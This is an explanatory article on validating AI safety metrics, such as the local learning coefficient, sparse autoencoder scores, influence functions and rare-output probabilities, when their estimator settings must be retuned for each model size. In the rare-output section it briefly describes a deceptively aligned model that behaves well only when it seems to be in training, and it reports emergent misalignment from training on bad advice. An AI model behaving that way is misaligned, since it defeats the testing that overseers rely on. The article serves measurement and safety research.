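# How to validate a safety metric whose estimator must be retuned for every model size

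## Why some safety metrics need retuning as models grow

AI safety researchers use numerical measurements, or metrics, to judge what a trained model has learned and how it may behave. Some metrics can be counted directly from the model, such as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). Others require an estimation procedure, such as a random sampler or a fitted approximation, whose settings a person has to choose. Settings that work on a model with ten million parameters often fail on one with ten billion, so researchers choose them again at each size. If the metric then has a different value for the larger model, the difference may come from the model or from the new settings.

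### Target quantity, estimator and setting

Suppose a biologist wants to know how many fish live in a pond. She catches 100 from a jetty, marks them, puts them back, waits an hour and catches another 100. If 10 of those are marked, roughly a tenth of all the fish are, so the pond holds about 1,000. The number of fish in the pond is the *target quantity*, which doesn't depend on whether anyone measures it. Marking and recapturing is the *estimator*, the procedure that uses the two catches to approximate the target quantity. The one-hour wait is a *setting*, a value the biologist has to choose.

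Then she moves to a lake with 10,000 fish. She marks 100 fish and waits an hour, which is too short for them to spread out. Of the next 100 she catches, 20 are marked, so she estimates that the lake has 500 fish. That looks as plausible as her estimate of 1,000 for the pond. She should have waited a week, but in that time some of the marks would fall off and push the estimate up, which didn't happen at the pond. Her pond and lake counts would then differ in method as well as location.

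Metrics for AI models have the same three parts. The target quantity is the property the metric is supposed to measure, defined independently of any procedure for measuring it. The estimator is the procedure that computes a number from a model and some data. The settings are the values the user must choose for the estimator, such as a step size or the length of a run.

### Four metrics and the settings they need

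The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained model's solution is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter values produce the same behaviour. The LLC describes how quickly the region around the trained parameters shrinks as we tighten the limit on how far the loss, the error that training reduces, may differ from its trained value. If the LLC is λ, halving this tolerance divides the region's volume by about 2 to the power λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its data or by finding a general rule, and that a number distinguishing the two would help predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. The software library *DevInterp* offers the LLC as a tool for detecting and locating structure as it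 forms during training. Users estimate the LLC with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that takes noisy steps near the trained parameters, and record how far the loss rises. They must choose a step size, an inverse temperature (how heavily the sampler weights low loss), a localization strength (how hard it pulls back toward the start), and the number and length of runs, called chains.

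A language model represents text as activations, long lists of numbers in which a single position usually mixes several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches one concept a person can name. An SAE score rates the quality of the dictionary, and so how far a safety researcher can rely on it to interpret the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that researchers score SAEs with indirect measures because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. One such measure, sparse probing, tests whether a simple classifier can recognize something like a profession from only a handful of features. An SAE's main setting is L0, the average number of features active on each token (a word or piece of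 a word). In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations out of 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, while one with an L0 of 5 blended correlated features throughout its dictionary. Yet the blended dictionary reconstructed the activations with a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction would have kept the wrong one.

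An influence function estimates which training examples are responsible for something a model does. The usual target is the leave-one-out effect, which is how the behaviour would change if developers retrained the model without a given example. Retraining once per example is impractical for a large model, so the estimator uses a formula, which up to sign is ∇φᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹∇ℓ. Here ∇φ is how the behaviour responds to small changes in the weights, ∇ℓ is how the loss on the training example responds, and H is the curvature matrix of the training loss. The setting that needs retuning is the damping constant δ, which keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

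*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) applied such scores to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area becomes harmful more generally. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting the most influential 20% of examples before retraining lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The damping constant can matter a lot. In one test in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining. The standard repairs to H also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect, according to earlier work cited in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). The damping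 constant can therefore alter what the formula measures as well as how accurately it does so.

A rare-output probability is the chance that a model, given an input from a specified distribution, produces a particular kind of output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied probabilities as small as one in a billion. They argue that these matter because a deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and an attacker may search for rare inputs. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only while it appears to be in training, might also misbehave on inputs that testers almost never draw. Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling because a one-in-a-billion event will almost surely not occur in that many runs. Their importance-sampling estimators bias the choice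 of inputs toward the output in question, then reweight the results to correct for the bias. A temperature sets the strength of the bias, and they tuned it separately for every combination of input distribution, model size and method. In theory, the reweighting gives the right answer on average at any temperature, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these estimators often return exactly zero for the rarest events.

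### What changes with model size

Parameter count is the most obvious change. SGLD adds a small random kick to every parameter it samples. If the kicks are independent and of typical size s, together they move d parameters a distance of about s√d. Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order, includes models of 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Kicks of the same size would move the larger model about 22 times as far. The effect also appears within a single network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes cutting the step size fivefold by hand as sampling expanded from one attention head (a small component) to larger parts and then the full model.

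Weights also differ in typical size, so a change of 0.01 is small for a weight of 1 but ten times the size of a weight of 0.001. Urdshals and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Pythia models to measure how much the models could tolerate before the loss rose by a fixed amount. When the noise was proportional to each weight, tolerance mostly fell as the estimated LLC rose, as expected. When the noise had the same absolute size for all weights, the relationship was less clear, and they suspect this was partly because weights changed in magnitude over training. Weight magnitudes can also differ between models of different sizes.

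The right settings also depend on the curvature of the loss. In a direction with curvature h, each SGLD update pulls the parameter back toward the minimum by a fraction proportional to the step size times h. If that fraction exceeds two, each update overshoots and lands further away than the last, and the run diverges. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size. For influence functions, the problem is in directions with low curvature. The formula multiplies each direction by 1/(h + δ), where δ is the damping. With δ at 0.01, damping barely affects a direction of curvature 1, but it reduces the factor for a direction of curvature 0.0001 from 10,000 to 99. A δ that has little effect in one model can exceed most of the curvatures in another. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore sets the damping in each layer to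 a tenth of that layer's average curvature, so the same rule gives each model its own values of δ.

Gradient noise is less visible. To save computation, SGLD estimates each gradient (the direction of steepest increase in loss) from a small batch of data, which introduces randomness beyond the noise that SGLD adds deliberately. The variance of the deliberate noise is proportional to the step size, while the variance of the batch noise is proportional to the step size squared, so a small enough step makes the batch noise negligible by comparison. The step size required depends on how much gradients vary between batches, which in turn depends on the model, the data and the batch size that fits in memory.

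Larger models need smaller sampling steps, and therefore more of them, but limited compute pushes researchers to take fewer. A single LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, and they halved the length of their chains for models of a billion parameters or more. Users of influence functions reduce computation in other ways. Paulo and colleagues compressed their gradients with a random projection, and when they extended the work from one model to ten others, they replaced the curvature correction with a simpler similarity score that takes less compute. The amount of compression can also affect other settings. Wang and colleagues found that some methods become more sensitive to damping as gradients are compressed less.

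### Two models, two sets of settings, four readings

The figures in this table are invented. A researcher has tuned settings A on a small model and settings B on a large one, and each cell shows the metric's value for one combination of settings and model.

| | Settings A (tuned on the small model) | Settings B (tuned on the large model) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 70 |
| Large model | 30 | 60 |

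In the full table, the large model scores 10 lower than the small one under both A and B, and switching from A to B adds 30 to both models' scores. Ordinary practice yields only two of the four cells, 40 for the small model under A and 60 for the large model under B, so the metric appears to rise by half with scale. Those two readings would also fit a table in which the settings made no difference and the whole rise came from the model, so they are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

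Running the other two pairings helps, but settings A may fail on the large model, which would make the 30 meaningless. Even if all four runs work, both true values could be 50. The table only compares readings with one another, so identifying the correct ones requires outside knowledge of the true values.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) with step sizes that span a factor of 300 across five experiments, because the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable. This doesn't affect comparisons between LLC values estimated with the same settings, but it would confound comparisons between values estimated with different ones. Stability is also a weak test of the settings, since a stable run can still give a wrong estimate. The choice of loss function can confound comparisons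 too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) estimates every model's LLC with the same fixed loss, because changing certain training settings changes the loss function.

### Three uses of a metric

How much this matters depends on how the metric is used. The most demanding use is comparing its absolute value with a threshold. If a model has a one-in-100-million chance per query of giving out dangerous instructions, a billion queries should produce about ten such answers, but an estimate ten times too low predicts one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes this kind of reasoning for deciding how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This reasoning requires evidence that the estimate is accurate in absolute terms at the model size in question, and some idea of which way it errs. Parulekar and Liu found that their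 estimator, which had the lower bias, mostly performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate performed better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they may be in a safety audit. The LLC is not ready for use with thresholds on large models. Urdshals and colleagues list as an open problem that their LLC estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters.

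Ranking models, components or training examples needs less evidence. An error that shifts every reading equally doesn't change the order, so it is enough to show that errors are roughly equal, that differences exceed the noise, and that the order predicts something independent of the metric. Noise alone can make a ranking unreliable. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points, and on several metrics a different SAE came first for each starting point. Paulo and colleagues checked a ranking against an independent outcome. They sorted their training data by influence, divided it into tenths and trained a model on each. Misalignment mostly rose with influence, from about 20 percentage points below a random selection to about 20 above. But scores from one model worked less well for filtering another model's data, and the most influential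 examples differed across model families and sizes, so a ranking that is reliable at one size may not hold at the next.

Tracking change over training means comparing a model with earlier saved copies of itself (checkpoints) under fixed settings. Even a large error is tolerable here if it stays steady, so validation needs evidence that it does. Urdshals and colleagues say they focus on this use, hypothesising that the effect of the inverse temperature does not confound comparisons between training steps. The hypothesis could fail, because weights and curvature change during training as well as between models. In its favour, they found that the estimated LLC rises almost linearly with the number of levels a model needs when its weights are rounded to a coarse grid (R² of 0.98 or more over the checkpoints they fitted). This is support from an independent measurement, but both quantities rise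 during training, and any two rising curves will correlate to some degree. A smooth trend can also go in the wrong direction. Two of the scores Chanin tested fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

### The order of the work

To validate a metric, researchers first specify exactly what it should measure and how the estimator works, including every setting, so that they have a definite claim to test. They then run the estimator on cases whose true value they obtained independently. *From Global to Local* (2025) does this for samplers that estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), using deep linear networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, which are simple enough that theory gives their true LLC. Researchers have no such values for real language models, so they next plant a known feature or behaviour in a model and score how well the metric detects it. They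 must also run the metric on models without the property, because a metric that detects planted structure may also report it where there is none.

Choosing settings for a new model size makes sense only once the researcher knows which errors to expect. The runs at that size then need diagnostics that don't require the true value. If the estimator changes later, someone has to measure the same models with both the old and new versions before joining the two series of numbers.

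## How the local learning coefficient is estimated, setting by setting

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by replacing its definition with something a computer can sample. This introduces a step size, a temperature and a chain length, none of which are in the definition.

### The definition

Take a network whose trained parameters w* lie at a local minimum of the loss L, averaged over all the data the network could meet. Choose a small tolerance ε and consider every nearby parameter setting whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). (Here ε is an amount of loss. Further down it is the sampler's step size, because the literature uses the same letter for both.) As the tolerance shrinks toward zero, the volume of this region follows the law

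V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With one parameter and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and doesn't depend on w₂, the region is a strip that narrows but keeps its length, so λ is 1/2 again and the flat direction adds nothing to λ. A loss of w⁴ is flatter than w² near the minimum and gives λ = 1/4. The logarithm appears in cases such as w₁²w₂², where the region is a cross along both axes. Its area shrinks like √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

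A model with d parameters whose loss rises quadratically in every direction has λ = d/2. Neural networks have lower values because many changes to their weights leave their predictions unchanged.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, stress that the steepness of a quadratic direction has no effect on the LLC, so multiplying w² by 100 leaves it at 1/2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proved that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates also leaves it unchanged. At the settings people use, however, the estimate depends on both steepness and the choice of coordinates, which causes much of the trouble with retuning.

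### From a volume to an average loss

We can't directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so the estimator uses random draws near w*. Suppose the probability of drawing a setting w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. The larger nβ is, the closer the draws stay to the minimum of L.

By the volume law with m = 1, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1), the derivative of t^λ. The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a probability density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ, which gives the estimator:

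λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

E is the average over the draws. L_n is the loss on the n available examples, used in place of L because nobody has all the data. If random displacements barely raise the loss, the estimate is low.

Using L_n in place of L needs justification, since the true differences in loss near the minimum are tiny and a finite dataset easily distorts them. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that the method works if β = β₀/log n for some fixed constant β₀. The average of nL_n over the draws then equals nL_n(w₀) + λ/β plus a random error of order √(log n), where w₀ minimizes the true loss. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and multiplying by β gives λ plus an error that shrinks very slowly, like 1/√(log n). Suppose λ is 100, β₀ is 1 and the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The random error then has a standard deviation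 of up to about 1.9 with a million examples and up to about 1.3 with a trillion.

Watanabe's average runs over the whole parameter space, so a sampler would have to find the best minima anywhere in it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes this as far more difficult for large models than sampling around one known point. Lau and colleagues made the estimate local by adding a pull toward w*. Their draws follow the distribution

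p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

where γ is the localization strength.

### The sampler

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces approximate draws from this distribution by starting at w* and repeating one update:

w_(t+1) = w_t + (ε/2) [ −nβ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w* − w_t) ] + noise

From here on, ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets moves the parameters downhill, using the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples. The second term pulls them back toward w*. The noise is a fresh Gaussian number with variance ε for each parameter, and it keeps the chain from settling at a minimum. The estimator averages the loss over the steps.

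Published settings vary greatly. The table gives settings for three kinds of model. Lau and colleagues used ResNet18, an image classifier, and Hoogland and colleagues used a one-layer language model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used small transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships.

| Setting | Image classifier | Language model | Regression transformer |
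|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, nβ | about 4,600 | 22 | 30 |
| Localization strength, γ | 1 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Step size, ε | 0.0000002 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size, m | 2,048 | 100 | 1,024 |
| Steps per chain | 3,000 | 200 | 4,000 |

### Inverse temperature and localization strength

With n = 1 million examples, the standard choice of β = 1/log n makes nβ about 72,000. Multiplying the gradient by such a large number forces the user to cut the step size to keep the updates stable. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the gradient term eventually becomes much larger than the injected noise, and the sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains. They therefore use the batch size m instead of the dataset size n, setting nβ to m/log m, which is about 22 for a batch of 100.

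If nβ is too small, the samples spread so far that only the steepest directions affect the average much. Urdshals and colleagues report that the estimates change with nβ. In principle they shouldn't, because the factor of nβ in the estimator cancels the effect of sampling more or less widely.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer an explanation. They decompose the statistical patterns in a body of text into components called modes, ordered by strength. Under some assumptions about the model's gradients, they prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then reflects a simplified version of the data without the weak patterns, and the inverse temperature controls how much detail remains. On this account, two estimates at different values of nβ can both be accurate and still disagree, because they describe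 the same model at different levels of detail.

The localization strength γ limits how far the draws spread in directions where the loss is flat, to a typical distance of 1/√γ. If γ is too small, the chain can move to a region of lower loss, and the estimate may be negative. If γ is too large, the localization term outweighs the loss gradient, so the draws barely depend on the loss and the estimate falls toward zero.

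Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape. This rule gives a usable γ, but the estimate still depends on the value chosen. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the sampler's settings on a single trained model. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at each of several step sizes, so there was no range of γ over which it stayed constant.

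### Step size, chain length and burn-in

Step sizes well below the point where the chain diverges can still bias the estimate. Let f = ε(nβμ + γ)/2 be the fraction by which each update pulls the parameter back in a direction of curvature μ. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the gradients are exact, the variance of the draws is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − f/2). At f = 0.2, that direction's contribution to the estimate is 11% too high, and at f = 1 it is double what it should be. Running the chain for longer doesn't remove this error.

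Steps that are too small cause the opposite error, because the chain takes too long to spread out. Suppose the steepest direction has nβμ + γ = 10,000, and the user sets ε to 0.00004 to keep f at 0.2. In a gentler direction with nβμ + γ = 10, f is only 0.0002, and the variance needs about 2,500 steps to reach 63% of its final value. Until the variance gets close to that final value, the direction contributes too little to the estimate. If the step is small enough, the chain hardly moves and the estimate stays near zero.

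Every chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so the early steps lower the average. Users correct for this by discarding the early steps, called the burn-in period. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives an exact formula for this effect when the loss is quadratic. For the gentle direction above, with no burn-in, a chain of 200 steps captures about 4% of the correct contribution, and one of 5,000 steps captures 57%. Discarding the first 90% of the longer chain, as Lau and colleagues do in their experiments, raises its figure to about 85%.

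Too short a burn-in leads to underestimates of the coefficient. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a significant underestimate. Too long a burn-in wastes computation or leaves too few draws to average. Carroll and colleagues discard 2,500 of their 4,000 steps. Longer chains allow more burn-in but give the sampler more time to escape to a region of lower loss.

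### Batches, chains and preconditioning

A small batch makes the gradients noisier, which can spread the draws too widely, while a large one takes more memory and time. Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size had a negligible effect on the estimate across the sizes they tried. But under their rule of nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size, changing the batch size also changes the temperature. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,024 raises nβ from 22 to 148. A researcher who moves to a chip with more memory and enlarges the batch to fill it would measure the model at a different resolution, perhaps without noticing.

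Averaging over several independent chains divides random error by roughly the square root of their number. With too few chains, one unusual chain can dominate the result. More chains don't reduce an error they all share, such as one caused by too large a step size or too short a burn-in, so twenty short chains can give similar estimates that are all too low. Steps within a chain are also correlated, so a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a handful of independent draws.

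Hoogland and colleagues restart the random number generator from the same seed at every checkpoint, so each chain uses the same noise and batches. Neighbouring checkpoints then share much of their random error, which makes the curves over training smoother. This is sensible for tracking change, but the smoothness doesn't indicate how accurate any single value is.

Plain SGLD uses one step size for all parameters, so the steepest direction limits how far the others can move. Preconditioned samplers give each parameter its own step size. AdamSGLD, one of the samplers in *From Global to Local*, uses a step size of ε/(√v + a), where v is a running average of the parameter's squared gradients and a is a small constant. Parameters with larger gradients take shorter steps, so all the parameters spread out at more similar speeds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*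 uses an estimation method that adapts its steps in a similar way.

Preconditioning adds more settings. If a is too small, parameters with gradients close to zero take very large steps. If a is too large, it outweighs √v and every parameter has nearly the same step size. If the running average's memory is too short, it can react to every noisy batch, and if the memory is too long, it can lag behind the chain.

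In principle, preconditioning changes how fast the sampler explores but not the distribution it explores, because the noise is scaled along with the step. Rescaling the pull toward w* does change the distribution. The *Bridging* paper measures displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, so a matrix of large weights may move further than one of small weights. This changes which parameter settings count as close to w*, and therefore the estimate.

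### Watanabe's conditions and common practice

Watanabe's theorem applies as n grows with β₀ fixed. The rule nβ = m/log m doesn't meet this condition because, with a fixed batch size m, nβ stays the same however much data there is. β₀ therefore shrinks toward zero, and the draws never concentrate around the minimum. Collecting more data will then make the estimate more stable but won't bring it closer to the LLC.

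The theory also requires w* to be a local minimum of the true loss. A trained network is near one at best, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be near one at all. Hoogland and colleagues still found stable estimates throughout training when the localization was strong enough, and they call the reason an open problem. Chen and Murfet's work suggests a partial explanation, which is that a checkpoint that isn't a minimum for the full data may be close to one for the simplified data that the estimate reflects.

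Even at the end of training, the estimate is complicated by the fact that w* usually comes from fitting the same examples used to compute L_n. Watanabe warned against substituting the fitted minimum for the true one in singular models, where the gap between their losses on the training data is much larger than in ordinary statistics. Lau and colleagues made the substitution anyway and saw no harm in deep linear networks, where the true λ is known from theory. Watanabe's paper also gives a method that avoids this problem by averaging nL_n at each of two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, and dividing the difference between the averages by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. The loss at the minimum cancels, and the result still converges to λ.

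Other assumptions are harder to check. One of them, relatively finite variance, requires all the best parameter settings to make the same predictions and limits how much the log-likelihood can fluctuate near them. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is reasonable for real data. The theorem also assumes independent examples, but language models train on overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues tested the effect of such dependence in regression transformers by comparing their usual loss with one that respects independence. Both losses ranked the checkpoints in the same order and gave almost identical values except at the last checkpoint.

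The definition of the LLC uses a ball with a sharp edge, which the estimator replaces with a gradual pull toward the ball's center. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or identified the conditions.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

When the loss is exactly quadratic, it is possible to calculate what a perfect sampler would return. In a direction of curvature μ, the excess loss is μw²/2, and the draws have variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average excess loss is therefore μ/(2(nβμ + γ)), and multiplying by nβ gives that direction's contribution. Writing τ for nβ and r² for 1/γ, and adding up the directions, the estimate is

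λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i)

A direction contributes almost 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²), exactly 1/4 if its curvature equals 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. So the estimate is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a cutoff, which the user sets by choosing nβ and γ.

A model whose loss is quadratic in all three of its parameter directions, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001, has a true LLC of 1.5, because each quadratic direction adds 1/2 whatever its curvature.

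| τr² | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 1.04 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

None of the shortfall comes from bad sampling. Reaching even 1.45 would take a τr² of about 9,000. Carroll and colleagues tune their sampler by looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Such a plateau is evidence that the sampler is accurate for the chosen nβ and γ, but all three estimates in the table could come from the middle of a plateau.

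The settings can also decide which of two models looks more complex. Suppose a second model has two directions of curvature 100 and one flat direction, so its true LLC is 1. At τr² = 1 its estimate is 0.99, which is above the first model's 0.75. At τr² = 100 its estimate is 1.00, just below the first model's 1.04. Each comparison uses the same settings for both models and a perfect sampler, but only the one at τr² = 100 gives the right order. Holding the settings fixed removes one source of confusion, but they still partly determine what the estimate measures.

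The formula also gives a rough idea of which directions are counted under the published settings in the earlier table. The cutoff is a curvature of γ/(nβ), which is about 0.0002 for the image classifier, 14 for the language model and 0.0003 for the regression transformer. But a chain also needs time to spread out along a direction, and it has enough only if the curvature is above roughly 1/(nβ × ε × steps). This second limit is about 0.4 for the image classifier, 0.08 for the language model and 0.2 for the regression transformer. If their losses were quadratic, localization would determine the cutoff for the language model, while chain length would determine it for the other two. Lengthening the image classifier's chains would then improve the sampling but also raise the estimate, because directions with lower curvature would be counted.

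This would matter less if real networks had a clear gap between steep and flat directions, because any cutoff inside the gap would give the same count. The *Bridging* paper looked for such a gap in the attention heads and other components of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, by computing the quadratic estimate from their measured curvatures. Between τr² = 10,000 and 100 million, each tenfold increase in τr² raised the typical estimate at least about fourfold, with no plateau to indicate a gap.

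## Testing the estimator where theory gives the exact answer

A quadratic loss has a known LLC but lacks the degeneracy that makes neural networks hard to sample. A better test needs a large model with degenerate minima whose exact LLC is known. Of the models that meet these requirements, deep linear networks are the most similar to modern neural networks.

### Deep linear networks and Aoyagi's formula

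A deep linear network multiplies its input by a sequence of weight matrices, W_N ··· W₂W₁x, with no nonlinear step in between. Adding layers doesn't let it compute anything a single matrix couldn't, but it makes the loss much more complicated. If the task is to match a target matrix B, a one-layer network has one solution, and the loss rises quadratically around it. With two or more layers, infinitely many sets of matrices multiply to B. For example, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the product unchanged. These solutions form surfaces that can cross, and where they cross the loss can be flatter than any quadratic.

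The only general way to compute an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. But in 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the LLC of deep linear networks. Aoyagi restates it and adds the case with biases in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025).

Let the layers have widths d₀ (the input) to d_N (the output), and let r be the rank of B, meaning the number of independent directions in its output. Each layer has a spare width of Δ_i = d_i − r. Take the ℓ + 1 layers with the least spare width, choosing ℓ so that the sum S of their spare widths is at least ℓ times the largest of them and less than ℓ times the smallest one left out. Then

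λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P

Here P is the sum of Δ_iΔ_j over all pairs of the chosen layers, and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The multiplicity m is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The formula gives the smallest LLC among the solutions, and some solutions can have a larger one.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, found a simpler description of λ as half the number of independent constraints that the weights must satisfy for their product to equal B, counted on the largest surface of solutions. If every layer has width d, the target B is zero and there are more than d layers, λ is d(d + 1)/4 whatever the depth. Such a network with 200 layers of width 100 has two million parameters and a λ of 2,525, compared with a million if its loss were quadratic in every direction.

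### Two cases small enough to work by hand

The smallest deep linear network has two weights and computes w₂w₁x. If the target is zero and the inputs have variance 1, the loss is w₁²w₂². This is the earlier example with the cross-shaped region, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2. All three widths are 1 and r is 0, so S = 3, ℓ = 2, a = 1 and P = 3. The formula gives the same values, λ = 1/8 − 9/8 + 3/2 = 1/2 and m = 2.

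We can also calculate the exact area of the cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| is less than s = √ε. In each quarter of the square, this region consists of a strip of area s next to the axis and the area under the curve s/w₁ from s to 1, which is s·log(1/s). The total area is therefore 4√ε(1 + ½log(1/ε)). Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print the multiplicity formula without the final + 1, which would give 1 here instead of 2, so even a case this small can reveal an error in the reference values.

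The area determines what a perfect sampler would return. With a million examples and the standard temperature, nβ is about 72,000. Exact draws from the square then give an estimate of about 0.42, which is 15% too low. The estimate is low because the estimator's derivation assumes that m is 1, and a higher multiplicity lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). This error hardly matters in a large network, where λ is in the thousands or more.

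When both layers have two inputs and two outputs, for eight weights in all, and the target is still zero, the formula gives λ = 3/2. The solutions fall into three overlapping families. W₁ is zero in the first and W₂ is zero in the second, and each of these conditions imposes four constraints. In the third, each matrix has rank one or less and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero, which imposes only three. A solution's LLC is half the smallest number of constraints among the families it belongs to. If both matrices are zero, the solution belongs to all three families and its LLC is 3/2. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity matrix, it belongs only to the first and its LLC is 2. Both networks compute the same function and have the same loss, but the second network's LLC is a third higher.

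### The first test, up to 100 million parameters

Zach Furman and Edmund Lau first reported a large test of this kind in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, and Lau and colleagues describe it in detail. They built random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, then reduced each matrix's rank to a random value with 50% probability. Each network generated its own training data, so its weights were an exact solution. They ran SGLD from that solution and compared the estimate with Aoyagi's λ.

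The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, whether the chain started from the exact solution or from trained weights. In a separate experiment, Furman and Lau followed one linear network through training as the rank of the product of its weight matrices rose in steps. The estimated LLC rose each time the training loss dropped, which is encouraging for using it to track change.

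The sampler needed different settings at different sizes, and Lau and colleagues say that users must tune them separately for each size.

| Approximate parameters | Step size | Steps per chain | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000001 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 0.00000005 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 93 |
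| 100 million | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 54 |

Between 100,000 and 10 million parameters, the step size falls fivefold while the number of steps stays the same. The chains in the larger networks therefore have a fifth as much time to spread along directions in which the loss changes slowly.

The run counts in the last column are also a concern. Lau and colleagues explain that the number of runs depended on their computing budget and that some chains diverged, but they don't say how many runs are missing for each reason. Elsewhere they report about 600 runs including failures, while the table lists 545. That would fit 100 attempts at each size, with 46 failures at the largest. If so, the accuracy at 100 million parameters was measured only on networks where SGLD didn't diverge, which may have been the easier ones.

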